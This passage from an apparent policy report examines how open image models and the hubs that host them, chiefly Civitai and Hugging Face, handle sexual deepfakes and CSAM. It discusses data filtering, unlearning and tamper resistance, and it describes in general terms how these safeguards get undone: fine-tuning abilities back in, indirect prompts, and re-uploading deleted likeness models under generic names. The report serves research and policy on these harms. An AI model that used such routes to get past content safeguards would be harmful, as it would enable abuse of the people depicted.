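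OMI wanted to break the link between artists' names and their styles. The encoder in version 2.0 suggests that a developer can weaken this link without removing the artists' pictures from the training data. Mostaque again advised disappointed users to fine-tune the names back in.

Filtering alone does not guarantee even the 2.5-fold difference. Alibaba said it had filtered all the training data for its open video model Wan 2.1 using adult-content scores, yet Wan became one of the most popular models for explicit video. Alibaba published no details of the filter and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was too weak or users trained the ability back in.

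Creţu and colleagues tested what a determined person can do with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what a large community chose to do, so their findings can both be right. The 186 adult models for version 2.x confirm that people could restore what the filter had removed. The small number suggests that most people didn't bother when they could use version 1.x for free.

This makes the comparison less encouraging. Extra effort may put off casual users, but many of the people who wanted adult content probably stayed with the older version, so the filter may have prevented little abuse. A filter would matter more in a model that was clearly better than the unfiltered ones already available. OMI hoped to build a competitive model but planned to keep adult content, so its filter would not have hindered sexual images of adults. For those, OMI relied on the base model's inability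 to depict real people, which would not have stopped anyone from making a likeness model.

### Unlearning and resistance to tampering

A developer can also train on a fuller dataset and suppress the unwanted ability afterwards. This is called unlearning, and it costs much less than training a new model but is less thorough. *HOSE* (2026), a November paper on erasing nudity, violence and the style of Van Gogh from diffusion models, notes that indirect prompts can still recover erased concepts. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a summary of their work, Kale and colleagues say current methods offer only probabilistic guarantees, whereas CSAM calls for strict ones.

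Erased abilities can also come back by accident. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that they can return after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, and gives Van Gogh's style as an example. If OMI had used unlearning to remove artists' styles, a hobbyist who taught the model to draw teapots might have accidentally restored one. The paper proposes blocking the weight changes most likely to restore the erased concept, and in its example the style then stayed erased. OMI would have needed something like this to guard against accidents, because people were supposed to fine-tune its model.

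Deliberate tampering is harder to resist. Kamachee and colleagues describe *GIFT* (2025), a method that made models resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit content while they could still learn from harmless pictures. A step is one small update to the weights. The method improves on filters that ordinary fine-tuning can undo, but it is still far from the standard of Creţu and colleagues, because training a model from scratch takes far more than 2,500 steps.

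To prevent CSAM, a model would ideally allow fine-tuning on images of children or on adult content, but not on both. Kale and colleagues say that researchers have hardly explored this, and that defences against harmful adapters in particular are lacking. Many existing methods also need examples of the content they are meant to block, and developers generally cannot legally possess CSAM. OMI's design would have made the problem harder. Its model would have been able to generate adult content from the start, so it would have had to resist learning to depict children at all, which would also have frustrated the illustrator of the school story.

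In the United States it is illegal to generate CSAM on purpose, even to test whether a model can do it. Thorn suggests instead testing separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic children. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes a version of this for April 2024 to April 2025. The company tested all its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity and reported no problems related to CSAM. A British police unit also tried to produce CSAM with Stable Diffusion 3 before its release, and could not.

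Those checks are useful for a model in the form its developer releases, but users of open models often work with altered versions. Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the developers of ten popular open video models reported testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. OMI could have done a simple version of such a test without breaking the law. Its model was supposed to be capable of adult content, so the important thing to test was whether it could draw children, first as released and then after the kinds of fine-tuning that hobbyists normally do.

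## Civitai and the control of models after release

If people can add a missing ability to an open model and share the result, the next place to stop its spread is the hub that hosts the file. A hub can refuse uploads, delete files and ban accounts, but it cannot recall copies. Civitai, one of OMI's founders, is the best-documented test of whether a community site will use these powers. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users in November 2024 and 12 to 13 million visitors a month.

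### Bounties and the first safeguards

In late 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer Buzz, the site's virtual currency, for the best model or picture made to their request. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online. Michele Alves, an influencer who was the subject of a bounty, told the reporter of being very afraid and not knowing what to do.

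On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published an investigation into pictures people were making with Civitai's own image generator. OctoML, which supplied the computing, had worried in internal messages that some of them "could be categorized as child pornography". According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai began that same day to block prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also added a component that steered the model away from drawing children whenever a prompt was sexual, and users could not turn this off. The list of names was incomplete, and reporters could still generate sexual images of other celebrities later that week.

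OctoML then blocked all explicit images and soon ended the contract. Civitai told users that the filter was too conservative, asked them to complain to OctoML, and almost immediately announced a possible replacement supplier. OctoML could block the images only until Civitai found another company.

All these safeguards applied to pictures made on Civitai's service. People could still download a likeness model and run it on their own computers. Civitai's rules allowed such models as long as the pictures advertising them were not sexual.

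Ghosh and colleagues later collected 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests to depict real people, of which 289 were for women and 31 for men. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but this is weak evidence of how people used the results, because someone who obtains a likeness model through an innocent request can use it to make any kind of image. The count may also be too low, because the language model that sorted the bounties would not process explicit images and classified those bounties from their titles and descriptions alone.

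Civitai's notice on bounties for real people said that only work-safe images were allowed and that the person depicted could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the innocent-looking requests but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones. Civitai banned these bounties in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that some remained on the site.

### Counting the likeness models

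The bounties were a small part of the supply. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the published models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, using the site's API. An initial check had shown that almost all models with this tag produced photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. The study found 34,439 such models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

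The method misses likeness models without the tag, so the true number was probably higher. Download counts do not measure how much abuse took place, since one file can be used to make thousands of sexual images or none. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the models "sexy" but only 77 "nude". These tags may understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had reason to be discreet.

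Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, mostly actors and musicians. But the "Celebrity" tag also covered much less famous people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer family of open image models. About 2,080 were likeness models. Of these, 96 percent depicted women and nine in ten were on Civitai. A few accounts had published many models, including one that had published 975 of those tagged "Celebrity".

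Under Civitai's policy, everyone had a right to their own likeness, but the policy did not clearly forbid models made of people without their consent. The site was stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai had told Thorn that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM. The comparison is imperfect because the law also deters people from publishing such models openly, but it suggests that Civitai hosted so many likeness models mainly because it allowed them.

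Civitai still allowed adapters depicting real people in June 2024, when it helped found the Open Model Initiative (OMI), so it could have ended up hosting adapters that undid OMI's promise about real people.

### Payment firms and the likeness ban

Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove adult content entirely or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried narrower restrictions first. That spring it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped people from earning money on likeness content and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes did not satisfy the processors, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* gives 23 May as the date card payments were to stop.

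On 22 May Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image of a real person. The ban also covered innocent pictures, and film characters if they looked like the actor. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says that specialist payment firms had made the removal a condition of further talks, and that it had to be complete that week. It also cites the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act.

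The payment firms explain the timing and breadth of the ban better than the laws do. The US act concerns intimate images and gave websites a year to prepare. The EU act, as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, mainly required companies to make AI-generated media identifiable. Neither act required Civitai to delete a work-safe model of an actor within a week. The new laws may have made the payment firms more nervous, but nobody has published the firms' reasoning.

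Reporters' influence on Civitai is clearest in December 2023, when the company introduced new safeguards on the day an investigation appeared. Their influence in 2025 is harder to separate from other pressures. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, attributes the series of policy changes to both payment firms and 404 Media's reporting, much of which was Maiberg's own. Law had a more direct effect when Civitai blocked UK visitors, blaming the Online Safety Act.

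Payment firms put similar pressure on a rival hub, Tensor.Art, which restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The firms achieved more in a few months than 18 months of criticism had. But they demanded that Civitai remove all adult content, most of which has nothing to do with NCII, and people depicted without their consent had no say in the firms' terms.

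### Moderation after the ban

After Civitai lost card payments, the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. In October Civitai turned Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the main site, into a separate work-safe site that took cards through the payment company Stripe. The main site kept its adult content. Civitai also stopped people from using free credits to make adult images, partly because, it said, abusers had used the credits to test its filters.

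A further split followed in April 2026. According to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a marketing page from the competitor Sogni, Civitai moved its full catalogue and adult content to another site that accepts only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* also mentions the second site.

Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes how its moderation changed over the same period. At the start of 2025 the company relied heavily on text rules covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, and an engineer might need days to deal with a new kind of abuse. In March it began scanning generated images with an AI model that interprets images. Policy staff could then rewrite a rule, test it on hundreds of images and put it into use within hours. In May the company launched Knights of New Order, a game in which users rate how explicit images are, and soon received millions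 of ratings a month. By November it also had software to detect celebrities and a partnership with Thorn to detect CSAM.

Civitai credits this system with the return of card payments. But a month earlier, it had said that processors objected to the open sharing of AI models no matter how strong its safeguards were. The simpler explanation is that Civitai offered Stripe a site without adult content.

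The new system may well be better than the old one, but Civitai reports only how much it handles and how fast, not how often it makes mistakes. The system is also better suited to judging pictures than models. Players can tell that a picture is explicit but not whether the person in it consented. As Maiberg notes, software that recognises celebrities cannot identify a model of somebody's classmate.

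Civitai's longer-term plan is to let other people run their own Civitai communities under their own rules, so that no payment company or government can shut them all down. This could make enforcement harder, because a ban on likeness models would then depend on each community's operator.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models under the ban, according to findings by Wagner and Cetinic reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban also inconvenienced the people it was meant to stop. Maiberg followed a Telegram channel devoted to AI-made NCII, where users complained that the models were gone before they could save them. One prolific creator said the removal "really affect me".

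Other users had started saving models as soon as Civitai mentioned pressure from payment firms. 404 Media checked Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models against an archive run by these users, and found more than 5,000 that people had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the number deleted, though there may have been more copies elsewhere. The uploaders had given the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them.

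Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy bans sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues disagree, citing a clause against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

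In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan they found 156 adapters depicting 141 female celebrities. Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which they suggest may be a delayed effect of Civitai's ban. But their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with the level of mentions before it.

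They also counted 17,702 requests on 4chan for someone else to make an image, of which only 62 received a reply with a picture or file. Some requesters may have got what they wanted in a separate post, but the number of requests suggests that many people who want NCII cannot make it themselves, so it matters to them whether a ready-made model is easy to find.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied another part of 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. They found links to 1,451 adult models, 98.7 percent of them on a single archive. Almost all the models there had come from Civitai or Hugging Face. The original host had deleted 63 percent of them at least once, but people could still download them. The study cannot show how many other deleted models disappeared for good, because it started from links that still worked.

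Reliance on one archive also means that whoever provides its servers could disrupt most of this supply. Cui and colleagues instead conclude that hubs should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

A ban on likeness models also leaves out most of the people in the images. Nearly all the adult models of specific people that Cui and colleagues found depicted female celebrities, but 56 percent of the 24,105 sexual images and videos they collected showed people who were not celebrities. Newer generators can work from one photograph, so an abuser does not need a likeness model. Cui and colleagues contrast their figure with 4.7 percent in earlier work, but that figure came largely from a site that allowed only celebrities, so the actual increase is probably smaller than the difference between the two figures.

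Civitai continued to host adult models that did not depict particular people. In autumn 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched for video models on Civitai and on an archive of its content. Alibaba's Wan 2 family accounted for 62 percent of the adult results and 41 percent of the rest. Wan also accounted for 94 percent of the adult videos on Civitai and 91 percent of the other videos. These figures cover adult material of every kind, much of which may be harmless, but they show that Civitai removed models of particular people while keeping models that could make explicit video.

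### Apps that run on a hub's own computers

Hugging Face also runs apps, called Spaces, that its users write and anyone can try in a browser. It has more control over these apps than over downloaded files, because it can switch off an app for everyone.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how Hugging Face used that control. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 tasks. They then used a language model to look for safeguards in the code of the apps that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these apps checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. The language model may have made mistakes, and this method would miss any safeguard outside an app's code.

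An app without safeguards might still be safe if its model could not make explicit images. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested nine models behind leading image-editing apps. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request for partial nudity, with no attempt to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine produced the image. The test was small, but it used tools that anyone could find on the site.

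They also set up their own image-editing apps, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73 percent as sexual, and 83 percent of those, roughly 650, as attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a picture. Women were the target in 95 percent of these attempts. Among the sexual requests, 6.7 percent, or about 53, concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved a recognisable person.

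Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, because they had not advertised the apps for adult use. But it could be too high, because people who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would reveal the number of users. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The study is strong evidence that people try to use general image editors for abuse, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do so across Hugging Face's 1.5 million apps.

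AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. It asked Hugging Face for better moderation but did not accuse it of creating the tools. On 5 August AI Forensics reported that it had built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce NCII, and that the prototype had automatically found such apps on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could run such a test before an app goes live and repeat it when the app's author changes the model.

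### Whom the law reaches

The US Take It Down Act mainly regulates publication. It covers both real and computer-generated intimate images and requires sites that host users' content to take them down (Rosenfeld and Myers, *2025 Take It Down Act*, 2025). Since 19 May 2026, these sites have had 48 hours to do so after a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline (Traverse Legal, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*). State laws still apply (Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025).

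A hub that displays users' pictures would therefore have to remove an intimate image of someone who complained, but could keep the model that made it. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that US law holds accountable only the people who post the images and the sites that host them, not people who make likeness models, teach others to use them or sell nudify apps. Traverse Legal warns that the act may apply to AI services that generate or store such images, so the legal position of apps is less certain. Some 4chan users said they had moved to encrypted groups because they believed the law did not cover such groups.

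The EU's ban on nudification apps, as Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, covers AI systems that are designed to make NCII or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It also covers AI-generated CSAM, and applies both to companies that develop the systems and to people who use them to make NCII. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

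The rule on safeguards could matter more than the rule on purpose-built apps, because the editing models that complied in AI Forensics' test were general-purpose. Responsibility is less clear when a user writes an app and Hugging Face runs it, or when a developer publishes only weights that somebody else builds into an app. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires hubs to have procedures for removing illegal content after a complaint.

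Hawkins and colleagues describe the UK's Online Safety Act as a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes, and note that the government later planned to criminalise making them. Medeiros and colleagues argue that even laws against making such images do not deter the people who supply the tools. For CSAM, the government also proposed to target the tools. Under its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, it would be an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce such material. That wording would cover the custom models that the Internet Watch Foundation found on a dark-web forum, but not a general base model, even one that people could easily adapt for abuse.
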